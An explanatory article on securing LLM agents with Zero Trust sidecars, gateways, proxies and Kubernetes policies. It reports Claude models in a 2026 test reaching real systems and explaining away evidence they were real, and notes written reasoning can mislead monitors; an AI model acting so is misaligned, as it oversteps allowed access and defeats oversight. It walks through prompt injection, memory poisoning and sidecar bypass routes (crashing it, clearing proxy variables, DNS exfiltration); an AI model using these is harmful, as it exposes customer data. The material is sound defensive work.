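# Zero Trust sidecars for LLM agents

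## Agents, the attacks on them, and what Zero Trust and sidecar mean

A Zero Trust sidecar for an LLM agent is a separate process that runs beside the agent and checks what it reads, stores and tries to do as it works. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model chooses a tool, receives the result and repeats this until a task is done. Zero Trust is a network security principle that every request must pass an identity and policy check, wherever it comes from. The word "sidecar" comes from cloud software, where engineers run a small helper program next to a main application without changing the application's code.

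Companies have given agents access to mail, customer records and payments, and the same agents read web pages, tickets and documents that strangers can write. Hostile text in these sources can cause an agent to act on it, using the agent's own legitimate permissions. Combining Zero Trust with a sidecar addresses this problem. The sidecar works at inference time, when the trained model is in use, and doesn't change the model's training.

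### The agent loop

Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can read customer tickets, search the shop's internal documents, issue refunds and send email. It also keeps notes from one session to the next. An employee asks it to work through this morning's tickets. The software around the model then assembles the context, which is all the text the model receives on that turn. At first, this contains the shop's standing instructions, the employee's request and a description of each tool. The model chooses a tool and its arguments, such as "read ticket 4012". The software runs the tool and adds the ticket's text to the context. The model then searches the documents for the returns policy, issues a refund of £30 and emails the customer. The software adds each result to the context before the model makes its next choice. The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit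 set by the shop.

In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a design for securing agents that run cloud infrastructure, Podala Narasimha (2026) identifies three features of this loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the context, so data from any tool can influence every later choice. The agent picks its tools and arguments at run time, so nobody can list its actions in advance. Agents also increasingly carry memory across sessions, so a single successful attack can persist. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, add that the same input can lead to different behaviour on different runs, and that nobody knows the length or cost of a run until it is over. They distinguish the context window, a finite buffer that holds the current conversation and tool results, from long-term stores, such as databases, that the agent queries as needed. The shop agent's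 notes are in a long-term store.

Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. An MCP server is a program that offers a set of tools and supplies, for each one, a description in ordinary language and a schema listing the arguments the tool accepts. The model reads both to decide when and how to call the tool. A tool's description can therefore carry hostile instructions, just as a ticket can, and Podala Narasimha counts it as a separate route of attack.

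### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The model receives its context, including the shop's rules, the employee's request and the customer's complaint, as one sequence of tokens (word fragments). Software usually marks the source of each part, and developers train models to give some parts priority over others. But the marks are just more input and the priority is only a learned tendency, so no mechanism stops the model from following a sentence in a ticket as if it were an order.

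Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, treat prompt injection as the latest case of an old fault, in which one channel carries both commands and data with no structural boundary between them. They compare it to SQL injection, an attack on databases. A careless website builds a database query by pasting a visitor's input into a line of SQL, the database's command language. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, rather than by getting better at spotting malicious input. The programmer fixes the structure of the command first, and the database then adds the visitor's input purely as a value.

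That fix works because SQL has a grammar, so a parser can find where the command stops and the value starts. English has no such grammar. "Please forward this to accounts" can be an instruction or a quotation depending on context, and the model has learned to follow instructions wherever they appear. Narisetty and colleagues cite measurements by Zverev and colleagues, who found that current models do not usably separate instructions from data, and that neither prompting nor further training reliably makes them do so.

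The measurements cover only existing models, and extending the conclusion to all future models relies on an unproven argument about how language models work. Models resist many attacks, but they sometimes fail, and an attacker can try again. Narisetty and colleagues quote Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a model the company has since superseded, from tests that placed hostile text inside coding tasks. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Newer models may do better on each of these numbers. But a defender who wants a guarantee needs something that anyone can inspect and verify, such as a parser, and nobody can yet verify how a model distinguishes who is giving it instructions.

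### Prompt injection, tool abuse and memory poisoning

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In direct injection, the attacker types the text to the model as a user. In indirect injection, the text is in content that the agent reads while working for somebody else, so the attacker doesn't need direct access to the agent. The two types are distinguished by the channel through which the text arrives, but the distinction isn't always clear. For example, an employee might paste a stranger's email containing an injection into the chat, so that the attacker's text reaches the model as part of a user's message.

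A well-documented indirect case is ForcedLeak, which researchers at the security company Noma disclosed in September 2025. It affected Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for agents. As the technology publisher O'Reilly describes it, an attacker could put instructions in the description field of an ordinary web form for sales enquiries. The text stayed in the customer database until an employee asked the agent to process that enquiry. The agent then followed the hidden instructions along with the employee's request, and sent customer data to an outside server. The server's domain was on Salesforce's trusted list but had expired, and the researchers had re-registered it for about five dollars, so the outgoing traffic appeared legitimate at every control in its path. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reported in July that the security company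 Zscaler had also found live websites with hidden text meant to push agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

Tool abuse is the use of an agent's legitimate tools for actions that nobody authorised. Podala Narasimha gives the example of an agent that is allowed to change how many copies of a program are running, and that sets the number to zero on a live system. The tool works as intended and the agent has permission to call it, but the arguments it passes cause the harm. Injection is one cause of tool abuse, but there are others. An employee with few rights may use the agent to reach things they could not reach directly, which security engineers call a confused-deputy attack. A model can also simply make a mistake. A check on the action itself covers all of these cases, whereas a check for hostile text covers only injection.

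Memory poisoning means planting false facts or instructions in what an agent stores and later reads back. The damage comes later than the attack. A different user's request may bring back the bad note as something the agent "knows" after the hostile text has left the context and the session that wrote the note has ended without incident. In July, *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) described memory poisoning as one of four ways that four research teams broke AI agents within ten days that month.

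One message can subject the shop to all of these attacks. Suppose ticket 4012 complains about a broken kettle, then tells the agent, in white text on a white background, to email the customer list to an outside address and remember that address as a verified finance contact. This injection is indirect because the instructions reach the agent through the ticket it reads, not through anything the employee typed. If the agent finds the customer list and sends it, it has abused two tools that the shop gave it for legitimate work. If it saves the address, it has poisoned its own memory, and a later request to "send the monthly figures to finance" could deliver them to the attacker even though that request contains no hostile text.

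Podala Narasimha cites an observation by the programmer Simon Willison, which Meta later turned into a design rule, that serious harm usually requires a session that combines untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powers, and a way to communicate outside or change something. Removing any one of the three sharply limits the damage. The shop's support agent is exposed because it has all three, and it could hardly do its work without them.

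### Zero Trust and the older ideas beneath it

Organisations long defended their networks at the edge. A firewall blocked outsiders, but anyone who got inside could move about fairly freely. The Jericho Forum, an industry group, was publicising this weakness by 2004, and John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term "zero trust". The standard account is NIST SP 800-207, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), as it is titled, tells defenders to assume that an attacker is already on the network and to give each user or program only the access it needs.

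Their model has two main parts. A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, using the organisation's rules and evidence about who is asking and in what circumstances. A policy enforcement point sits between the requester and the resource, and opens or closes the path according to that decision. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where everyone at the gates is trusted because they have passed through a security checkpoint. They call such an area an implicit trust zone. A checkpoint can't control what happens beyond it, so they keep the zone as small as possible by moving the checkpoint close to the resource it protects.

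The document is not strict about how often to check. Its definition refers to decisions on each request, but under one of its seven tenets access is granted by the session, and trust may have been evaluated "sometime recently". That is reasonable for a person at a desk, but an agent can start serving someone else mid-session. The shop's agent may be doing the employee's work at 9:00 and, after reading ticket 4012, a stranger's at 9:05, while still running as the same process with the same credentials. Logging in again wouldn't reveal the change, because the agent really is the shop's agent. Agents therefore need per-request checks, and these must focus mostly on what the agent is asking to do, since its identity will nearly always be valid.

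The idea of a compulsory checkpoint is much older than the name. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, describes a computer shared by people with different security clearances, one of whom is hostile but allowed to run programs on it. Keeping outsiders off the machine does not stop such a user. The study proposes a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, run on every such attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

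Anderson used GCOS III, an operating system of the day, to show how hard these requirements are to meet. Its hardware acted as a simple reference monitor by confining each user's program to its own area of memory. But the operating system suspended that check whenever it ran on a user's behalf, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would make the monitor between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions long, which is far too many to analyse. A security mechanism for agents faces the same two objections, that some path avoids it or that it has grown too large for anyone to vouch for, perhaps by including a language model of its own.

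Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* set out eight design principles, two of which recur throughout the literature on agents. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were therefore wary of saving time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. Least privilege gives every program and user only the rights that the job requires. The shop's agent has to send email, so to apply least privilege the shop has to restrict the email tool rather than remove it, for example by allowing replies only to customers with an open ticket.

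Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, fail-safe defaults, is to list what is permitted and refuse everything else. They reason that a forgotten permission makes a legitimate request fail, so the user complains, while a forgotten prohibition lets a forbidden request through, perhaps without anyone noticing. The case for listing permissions is even stronger for an agent that makes up its own sequence of actions, because no one can foresee everything that would need prohibiting.

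### Where the sidecar comes from

A container packages a program with everything it needs to run and isolates it from other programs on the machine. *Design patterns for container-based distributed systems* (Burns and Oppenheimer, 2016) describes arrangements of containers that had become common, and identifies the sidecar as the most common. In its example, a web server writes its logs to a local disk, and a second container, the sidecar, copies them to central storage. The web server needs no code for the copying. A separate team can build, test and update the sidecar, and can attach it to any other program that produces logs.

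The log saver only collects files, but a security check has to intercept traffic. Burns and Oppenheimer used a different name, ambassador, for a container that the main program's communication passes through, while the program runs as if it were communicating directly with something local. Later usage extended "sidecar" to cover ambassadors too. In a service mesh, a layer of infrastructure that manages traffic among the many small services of a cloud application, the proxy beside each service is called a sidecar, though it does the work of an ambassador.

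Service meshes also brought sidecars and Zero Trust together. *ABAC for Microservices-Based Applications Using a Service Mesh* (NIST, 2021) explicitly connects the mesh to Anderson's reference monitor. ABAC, or attribute-based access control, uses rules about the properties of the requester, the resource and the situation. The paper treats the sidecar proxy as an enforcement point outside the application, which a central security team can update without changing the application's code. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023) extends the approach to applications spread over several clouds. One of its sample policies lets one service contact another on a single port, and only to read pages under a path named "public". The table shows Anderson's requirements alongside the service mesh and what each would require of a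 sidecar in the shop.

| Anderson's requirement | How a service mesh meets it, according to NIST | What it would demand in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can tamper with it | The policy code runs as a separate process and shares no memory with the application | The agent cannot edit the sidecar's rules or stop its process, even when it runs code |
| The system always invokes it | Proxies intercept requests entering, leaving and passing between services | No email, refund or saved note takes a path around the sidecar |
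| People can analyse and test it completely | Operators test its decisions on shadow traffic and live requests | The code that makes the final decision stays small and predictable |

The last row describes a weaker standard than Anderson's. He wanted a mechanism small enough to analyze completely, and he argued that a team's failure to break into a system shows nothing about whether it is secure, although a successful break-in does reveal a flaw. Trying a proxy on live requests is useful, but it is closer to the kind of evidence Anderson distrusted and gives less assurance than the reference monitor was originally meant to provide.

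One advantage of the sidecar pattern also becomes a weakness when the sidecar handles security. Burns and Oppenheimer liked that the web server could keep running if its log saver crashed. But if the shop's agent can keep running after its sidecar crashes, an attacker's simplest plan is to crash the sidecar. A security check therefore has to fail closed, refusing any request it cannot finish checking. The drawback is that the shop's agent stops working whenever its sidecar does.

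### The model as an untrusted component

An ordinary service in a mesh behaves as its code specifies, and engineers can read that code. Podala Narasimha points out that an agent's behaviour depends on a model, a prompt and all the content that enters its context during a task. Some of that content comes from strangers, so engineers cannot determine what an agent will do by reviewing its code. The first defences against injection were designed to detect hostile text, and attackers who studied them got past most of them. Narisetty and colleagues describe a second generation, which leaves the model unchanged and applies a fixed rule to its choices before they take effect.

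Podala Narasimha states the assumption behind this in its strongest form: once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument. Every safeguard has to hold even then, so the design can't trust the model, the agent's process, its context, retrieved documents, tool descriptions from unapproved sources or any code the agent writes. Steinder and Franke draw on the history of operating systems to reach a similar conclusion, that safety has to be built into the infrastructure because the platform can enforce good behaviour and a prompt can't. A sidecar suits Zero Trust because the check on a model assumed to be hostile has to run in a process the model does not control, and a process beside the agent can inspect each request before it takes effect. The check can also run elsewhere, and Podala Narasimha's own design puts the main check on tool calls in a gateway,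 a checkpoint that many agents share. ACF-SDK, an open-source project, uses a sidecar.

"Zero" trust is something of an exaggeration. Podala Narasimha still trusts the policy engines, the gateway, the identity provider and the machinery that runs the containers, and an organization that relies on a sidecar must trust that too. The rules may also be wrong. In ForcedLeak, a destination check would have passed because the destination was on the approved list. The case for this architecture also rests partly on reasoning so far, since Podala Narasimha's paper analyzes four attacks in theory and reports no measured success rates.

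A sidecar could intervene at several points in the shop's handling of ticket 4012. It could examine the ticket's text before the model receives it. It could block the search that retrieves the customer list, since a complaint about a kettle doesn't require it, or block the email, since the recipient is not the customer who wrote in. It could also block the note that calls the attacker's address a verified finance contact, or at least record that the claim came from a customer's ticket. Blocking only the email would keep the customer list in the shop, but the attacker's address would remain in the agent's notes, and the agent could use it the next time somebody asked it to write to finance.

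## Where the sidecar sits and how traffic is forced through it

The sidecar can block the search, the email or the note only if that traffic passes through it. The shop's data moves between components at five points during the morning's work, and handling ticket 4012 involves nearly all of them.

The employee sends a request to the agent from a chat window (user to agent). The agent calls the ticket tool, and later the refund and email tools (agent to tools). The ticket tool returns the ticket's text, which is added to the context (documents to model). On every turn, the agent sends the whole context to the company that hosts the model, usually over an encrypted internet connection, and receives either an answer or the name and arguments of a tool to call (agent to model provider). The agent also saves notes and reads them back in later sessions (agent to memory).

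The same text often crosses the agent's boundary several times. The hostile instructions in ticket 4012 arrive as a tool result, then go out in the next request to the model provider and in every later one, because each request includes the full history. Once the agent has fetched the customer list, it also goes to the provider, even if the sidecar blocks the email. Some crossings don't use the network. The agent may keep its notes in a file on its own disk, or start a tool as a child process and exchange text with it directly, which MCP allows.

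### Four places to put the check

A hook is a line in the agent's code that sends data to the sidecar and waits for a verdict. ACF-SDK's sidecar receives its requests this way. Hooks can give the sidecar better information than any other placement because they run before encryption and let the developer pass the tool's name, its arguments, the employee's identity and the source of each piece of text as separate fields. A hook can also check a note stored on a local disk.

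But a hook protects only the code that calls it. Suppose the shop's developers put hooks in front of the refund and email tools, and a colleague later adds a tool that sends reports to a partner's server. If the colleague forgets the hook, the sidecar never receives the reports and its logs look normal. A library that makes its own requests can also bypass the hook, as can any script the agent writes and runs. A hook also runs inside the agent's process, which Podala Narasimha assumes the attacker controls, so hostile code there can skip or replace the hook.

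The calling code must obey the verdict, too. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026), a memory system for agents, separates advisory verdicts from ones that block a tool call. It intercepts calls through a hook in the agent, guardrails in a proxy, and hooks in the developer's toolkit. Because two of these are hooks, only the proxy could catch a request from code written without security in mind, and only if the request goes through the proxy. The system's roughly 2,200 software tests check that the parts work as designed, not whether someone could bypass them.

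With a transparent proxy, the developer doesn't have to remember to route traffic through the sidecar. The agent opens a connection to the model provider as usual, and the operating system redirects it to the sidecar. Because the connection is encrypted, the sidecar has to terminate the encryption to read the request. It presents a certificate for the provider's domain, signed by a private authority that the agent's container is configured to trust. It then reads the request and opens a second encrypted connection to the real provider. Without decryption, the sidecar can detect little more than which host the agent contacted and how much data it sent.

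With the traffic decrypted, the proxy can read the context sent to the model, the tool call in the model's reply, and the arguments of any tool the agent reaches over the web. But it needs a parser for each protocol to reconstruct their meaning from the bytes, and it can't tell which employee started the task unless the agent includes that in the request. Some programs accept only one known certificate for their server and stop working behind such a proxy, which tempts operators to exempt them.

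The third option is a gateway, which Podala Narasimha places between all of a company's agents and all of their tools. He suggests agentgateway, an open-source project now under the Linux Foundation. The gateway authenticates the agent and the user, sends each tool call and its arguments to a policy engine, limits the rate of calls and logs them. It also stores a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each tool's description when somebody approves the tool. If the description later changes, perhaps because the tool's owner has added hostile instructions, the gateway quarantines the tool's server.

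A gateway outage stops every agent that uses it, while a sidecar outage stops only one. But a gateway gives the security team a single place to change a rule, and it can detect when forty agents together issue far too many refunds even though each stays within its own limit. Routing model traffic through the gateway is optional in Podala Narasimha's framework, and in the reference design the agent contacts the model provider directly. An email the employee pastes into the chat would therefore reach the model without passing through the gateway.

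A gateway also can't stop an agent that reaches a tool by another route, so Podala Narasimha repeats the most important rules at the resource itself. If an agent steals a credential and contacts the Kubernetes control interface directly, that interface still blocks it from shutting down every copy of a program. The shop could similarly have its payment service cap refunds, no matter who requests them.

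Kernel-level monitoring works at a lower level. On Linux, eBPF lets operators load small programs into the kernel, the core of the operating system, that run whenever a process opens a file, starts another program or makes a connection. Podala Narasimha uses Tetragon, a tool built on eBPF, to kill any process in a code sandbox that tries to open a file of access tokens. This kind of monitoring works regardless of which library or language the process uses, but it reveals very little about the purpose of an action. For example, a reply to the kettle customer and an email containing the customer list both appear as a connection to the same mail server.

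| Placement | What it can inspect | How an action gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Hook that calls a sidecar | Whatever the developer passes to it, before encryption | The code never calls the hook, or ignores the verdict |
| Transparent proxy | Decrypted network traffic, including model requests and replies | The action uses a local file, a child process or traffic exempt from redirection |
| Shared tool gateway | Tool calls and results from many agents | The agent has a direct route to the tool |
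| Kernel-level monitoring | Files opened, programs started and connections made | The action looks ordinary at this level |

### Making the proxy unavoidable in Kubernetes

Kubernetes, the most widely used system for running containers across many machines, groups them into pods. Steinder and Franke define a pod as a set of containers that run together and share a network namespace, so they have the same network address and set of ports. The agent and its sidecar are two containers in the same pod.

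Developers would forget to add a sidecar to every pod by hand as easily as they forget a hook. Kubernetes can add it for them through a mutating admission webhook, a service that it calls before creating a pod and that can edit the pod's definition. *Agent Trust Enforcement for Autonomous AI Systems* (Sharif, August 2026) describes a webhook that inserts a security sidecar into every pod that appears to contain an agent. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards. It is one person's work in progress, has no official standing, and expires in February 2027. Its default sidecar comes from Sharif's company, CyberSecAI.

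Sharif makes the webhook fail closed, so Kubernetes refuses to create pods while the webhook is down. This does not help if the webhook is running but fails to recognise an agent. The webhook identifies agents by a label on the pod's namespace (a named division of the cluster), an annotation on the pod, or an environment variable with a name such as OPENAI_API_KEY. But Sharif also wants the sidecar to hold all the keys, so an agent that follows this advice might lack the variable that would have identified it. An annotation can also switch injection off, and it overrides everything else. Sharif recommends a further admission rule to stop people from using it without permission.

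If the agent starts before the sidecar is ready and nothing redirects its traffic, its first requests go out unchecked. Kubernetes runs "init containers" in sequence before a pod's main containers, so an operator can use one to set up the redirection. The sidecar can be the next init container and keep running, with a startup probe that delays the agent until the sidecar responds. Sharif specifies a readiness probe and a liveness probe, which Kubernetes uses to determine when to send traffic to the pod and when to restart a container, but neither makes the agent wait.

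Sharif allows two ways to route traffic through the sidecar. The first uses iptables, the Linux firewall tool, to redirect connections whether or not the agent cooperates. The second sets the environment variables HTTP_PROXY and HTTPS_PROXY, which relies on the agent's cooperation and enforces nothing. Many libraries send their web traffic to the sidecar when these variables are set, but a script that the agent writes can clear both in one line. Database clients generally ignore them, so a sidecar that depended on them would probably never receive a database query.

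Default-deny egress is meant to block traffic that redirection misses. A pod can normally connect to any destination. The Kubernetes documentation page *Network Policies* gives a short policy that selects every pod in a namespace and permits no outbound traffic. The operator then adds policies for the destinations the pods need. Podala Narasimha permits an agent to reach only the cluster's name server, the gateway and the model provider. Standard policies work with addresses and ports, and a provider's addresses change, so the framework uses Cilium, networking software that can permit a destination by its host name. Microsoft's and Google's managed Kubernetes services have their own equivalents. Amazon's does not, so operators there have to install Cilium or force outbound traffic through a proxy.

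Even this short list leaves a gap that Podala Narasimha doesn't include among the remaining risks. The sample policy lets an agent look up any name on the internet, and a lookup can carry data. If the agent looks up a name under the attacker's domain, the query reaches a server the attacker runs, along with any text the agent has put at the front of the name. An operator can close the gap by allowing lookups only for the permitted hosts.

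### Two containers, one address

Kubernetes network policies apply to the whole pod, including both sidecar and regular containers, so a policy that lets the sidecar reach the model provider also lets the agent reach it. The agent could then bypass the sidecar and connect directly.

Sharif's draft has this problem. It recommends one policy that lets the agent out only on port 15009, where the sidecar listens, and another that lets the sidecar reach models, databases and other services. Both have to select the same pod. Kubernetes combines the permissions of all the policies that apply to a pod, so the agent can reach the sidecar's destinations too. If the operator leaves out the second policy, the sidecar can't reach those services.

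The first policy also names a port but no destination, so Kubernetes allows traffic to port 15009 on any machine, including an attacker's. It doesn't govern traffic between the agent and the sidecar, because network policies cannot block traffic within a pod. The policies as written don't support Sharif's conclusion that the agent could not reach outside resources directly even if it got past the sidecar.

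The two containers can't be told apart by address, but a firewall rule can distinguish them by the numeric user ID that Linux attaches to every process. In Sharif's draft, the sidecar runs as user 1001. A rule can redirect all outgoing traffic except that user's. Without the exception, the sidecar's own requests would loop back to it. Service meshes commonly use this technique. It works here only as long as the agent can't run as user 1001 or rewrite the rule.

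The operator therefore has to remove some of the agent's privileges. Linux divides the administrator's powers into "capabilities", including one for changing firewall rules and another for switching to a different user. Sharif removes every capability from the sidecar but sets no such limits on the agent's container, where they matter more. Podala Narasimha applies Kubernetes' "restricted" security profile to namespaces that contain agents, which removes both capabilities. The profile still allows a pod's definition to give the agent the sidecar's user ID. It also blocks any init container that sets up the redirection, since that container needs to change firewall rules. Operators who use the profile have to install the rules from outside the pod, usually through the cluster's networking software.

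A gateway in a separate pod avoids most of these difficulties because it has its own address. The operator can use network policies to let the agent's pod reach the gateway but nothing outside the cluster, and let the gateway's pod make the outside connections. These policies can't redirect traffic to the gateway, but they can block every other route out of the cluster, so an outside request that doesn't go through the gateway fails. An agent that bypasses its sidecar still has to go through the gateway. If the operator accepts Podala Narasimha's assumption that the agent is fully compromised, the sidecar is a good place for detailed checks, but the barrier the operator relies on should be outside the pod.

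Network policies need to be tested. Kubernetes accepts a policy even if the cluster has no software to enforce it. According to its documentation, such a policy has no effect. A new policy can also take time to take effect. A pod that starts before then may run unprotected, and Kubernetes provides no way to tell exactly when protection begins. Depending on the software, a connection that was already open when the policy changed may stay open.

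### Boundaries in the prompt

In 2026, Anthropic's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations from test environments that everyone believed were isolated but nobody had checked. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the tests, which measured the models' hacking ability in environments built by an outside company, Irregular. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the internet open. The earliest of these incidents dated from April, but neither company knew about the open connection until Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in July. In a September assessment, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed.

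The prompt may have made things worse by telling the models that they had no internet access. They often treated the real systems they reached as part of the exercise. Anthropic at first accepted this as an honest mistake. By September it had decided that the models were also explaining away strong evidence that the systems were real, and it judged their behaviour reckless. It still believed that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

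Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration. Its practices for outside testers now call for no internet access by default, with the model's own interface as the only permitted outside connection. The keys for that interface stay outside the environment, and testers should verify the configuration before every evaluation. Anthropic also advises testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a claim that there is no access may be false. An instruction in the context cannot block access by itself, so something outside the model has to enforce it.

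The circumstances were unusual because the testers had asked the models to break into systems and had switched off safeguards that normally accompany them. But the shop could make the same configuration error, and a prompt telling its support agent to contact only customers would not close an open connection. As a simple precaution, a scheduled program inside the agent's container can try to reach a forbidden address and raise an alarm if it succeeds. Even a correctly sealed environment may have flaws. Anthropic began its review because OpenAI had disclosed in July that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability.

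### Sharif's gates and trust levels

The sidecar has to interpret the traffic it receives. Sharif argues that the proxy in an ordinary service mesh can't do this for agents, because it decides mainly by source and destination. To the proxy, a call to a model looks like any other web request, and a database connection that reads an order looks like one that deletes the whole orders table. Sharif adds that a mesh keeps no signed record for auditors, can't revoke a particular agent or model everywhere at once, and doesn't protect a password stored in the agent's own environment.

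The argument is strongest for databases and models. For web requests, the difference is smaller than claimed, because Chandramouli and Butcher's example mesh policy already restricts the request's path and type, and Sharif's sidecar relies on much the same information. Sharif recommends running the sidecar alongside the mesh.

Sharif's sidecar has three gates. The LLM gate reads the model name in each request, the database gate reads the first keyword of each SQL command, and the API gate reads the method and address of other web requests. Each gate assigns the operation a required trust level from L0 to L4 and allows it if the agent's level is at least as high. When several requirements apply to a database query, such as one for the command and one for the table, the gate applies the highest one.

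| Level | Database | Web requests | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, read-only | Read rows | GET (fetch) | Small models for search or summaries |
| L1, general purpose | Add rows | POST (submit) | General models without tool calling |
| L2, specialist | Change rows | PUT, PATCH (replace, modify) | Models that call tools |
| L3, compliance-logged | Delete rows, or use personal data | DELETE; financial, medical or legal services | Models used in regulated decisions |
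| L4, critical | Destroy tables, change access rights | Irreversible changes | Models that control safety-critical equipment |

Sharif recommends L1 for customer service agents, but the shop's agent couldn't work at that level. Its model calls tools, which requires L2. It also looks up customers' email addresses, which count as personal data and require L3. The levels are cumulative, so an agent raised to L3 to read an address can also delete rows from any table that the shop hasn't given extra protection. Sending the customer list to a stranger and replying to the customer with the broken kettle are probably both ordinary POST requests. A single sensitivity scale doesn't account for whose data the agent is sending and to whom, which matter most here.

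The database gate's reliance on the first keyword is also risky. Sharif puts commands that begin with EXPLAIN at L0 because they normally just describe how the database would run a query. But in PostgreSQL, EXPLAIN ANALYZE followed by a deletion carries out the deletion.

Other parts of the draft are unfinished. The LLM gate has to read the body of an encrypted request, but Sharif includes no step to make the agent trust a certificate from the sidecar. L4 operations require human approval, which the agent's own software must obtain before retrying, but Sharif does not specify how the sidecar would recognise an approved request. An unlisted agent can also call an unlisted model, although Sharif describes the system as default-deny. An agent with no assigned level receives L1, and a model missing from the policy requires only the default level, which is normally L1. A sidecar can start without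 a policy file and run on these defaults.

The evidence ledger is more fully worked out. The sidecar records every decision to allow or refuse a request, and links each record to the one before it. If *r*ₙ is the content of record *n*, its hash is

*h*ₙ = SHA-256(*r*ₙ, *h*ₙ₋₁)

where SHA-256 is a standard function that produces an effectively unique fingerprint of its input. The sidecar then signs the hash with a private key. Anyone who alters an old record changes its fingerprint and breaks the link to the next one, and an auditor can detect this by recomputing the chain. Removing records from the end leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid, so the auditor also needs to know how long it should be. By default the ledger is in temporary storage that disappears with the pod, and the shop would need to copy it elsewhere. A request that never went through the sidecar leaves no record at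 all.

Each sidecar checks a signed revocation list every 30 seconds by default and refuses all requests from any agent, or to any model, on it. The entries are numbered, and the sidecar rejects a list whose latest number is lower than one it has already processed, so an attacker can't replay an old version. If the sidecar can't reach the list for five minutes, it refuses L3 and L4 operations but continues to allow the rest. An attacker who blocks the list could therefore keep a compromised agent working at L2, where it can still send POST requests and change records. Operators can choose to refuse everything instead, but then every agent stops whenever the list is unavailable.

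### What no placement can inspect

In all four placements, a proxy can read only the context that goes into the model and the text that comes out, not the computation inside it. The text may include some written reasoning, but Anthropic notes that models do not always write down everything they are thinking, and what they do write can mislead a monitor. When Anthropic tested new monitors on its incident transcripts, the ones that read the models' reasoning would have missed the most serious case, because they too accepted the model's argument that its surroundings were simulated. A sidecar that judged the shop's agent by its explanation could likewise be wrongly convinced that a recipient is a "verified finance contact", so the recipient's address is better evidence.

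The proxy also can't inspect everything that happens at the model provider. Some providers run tools such as web search on their own machines, so the search never crosses the shop's network, and the proxy can inspect only what appears in the request and the reply. Podala Narasimha also lists the model connection as a remaining risk because the provider has to receive the context, including any customer data in it. Egress rules can't remove this risk without cutting off the model, but the shop can reduce it by keeping unnecessary data out of the context.

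Further controls can at least contain the risks of code that the agent writes. Suppose the agent writes a script to sort the morning's complaints and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated environment for untrusted programs. A hook can pass the script to the sidecar before it runs, but reading a program doesn't reliably reveal everything it will do. A proxy can't observe the script's work on local files, and a gateway receives only the request to run it. Podala Narasimha's framework therefore gives sandboxes no credentials and normally no outside connections, and creates a new one for each session. It also isolates them from the host's kernel with either gVisor, which itself handles a program's requests to the operating system, or Kata Containers, which gives each pod a small virtual machine.

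This isolation may interfere with the kernel monitoring that Podala Narasimha also recommends. If gVisor or the virtual machine's own kernel handles the script's attempt to open a file, a monitor in the host's kernel may detect a different request or none at all. The shop would need to test whether, in its own sandbox, Tetragon still kills a process that tries to read a token. The script's output still has to return to the agent as a tool result, so the sidecar can check it before the model reads it.

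## How the sidecar reaches a decision

The open-source organisation C2SI maintains ACF-SDK (Agentic Cognitive Firewall) and has published enough of its design to trace a piece of text from a hook to a verdict. According to the architecture document, the policy enforcement point is a small Python library inside the agent, and the policy decision point is the sidecar, a separate Go program.

The first version has four hooks:

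| Hook | When the agent's code calls it | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| on_prompt | A user's message arrives | The employee's request |
| on_context | Before retrieved text enters the context | The returns policy |
| on_tool_call | Before a tool runs | A refund or an email |
| on_memory | Before the agent reads or writes a stored note | The "verified finance contact" |

None of these hooks quite fits a ticket, which reaches the agent as a tool result. The developers have postponed a hook for tool results to a second version. Until then, the shop has to pass each ticket to on_context, which the developers meant for passages retrieved from a document store (retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG).

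### The signed message

The library puts the text into a JSON object, a common format for structured data, along with the hook's name, the session and the text's provenance, meaning where it came from. It sends this object through a Unix domain socket, a channel between programs on the same machine. A 54-byte header comes first:

| Field | Bytes | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Magic byte | 1 | A fixed value that lets the sidecar quickly reject data meant for another program |
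| Version | 1 | Identifies the version of the message format |
| Payload length | 4 | Gives the length of the JSON object |
| Nonce | 16 | A random number that the library uses only once |
| HMAC | 32 | The signature |

The library computes the signature as

signature = HMAC-SHA256(*k*, version ‖ length ‖ nonce ‖ payload)

where ‖ means "followed by" and *k* is a secret key that the library and the sidecar share. HMAC is a way of mixing a key into a hash, so that nobody can produce the right result without the key. The sidecar repeats the calculation and drops the connection if the results differ. This prevents another program on the machine from inventing a request or altering one on its way. A small alteration could be enough, because changing a message's provenance from "user" to "memory" cuts its risk score by 40%. The signature doesn't help against code that has taken over the agent,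 since that code can use the agent's own copy of the key.

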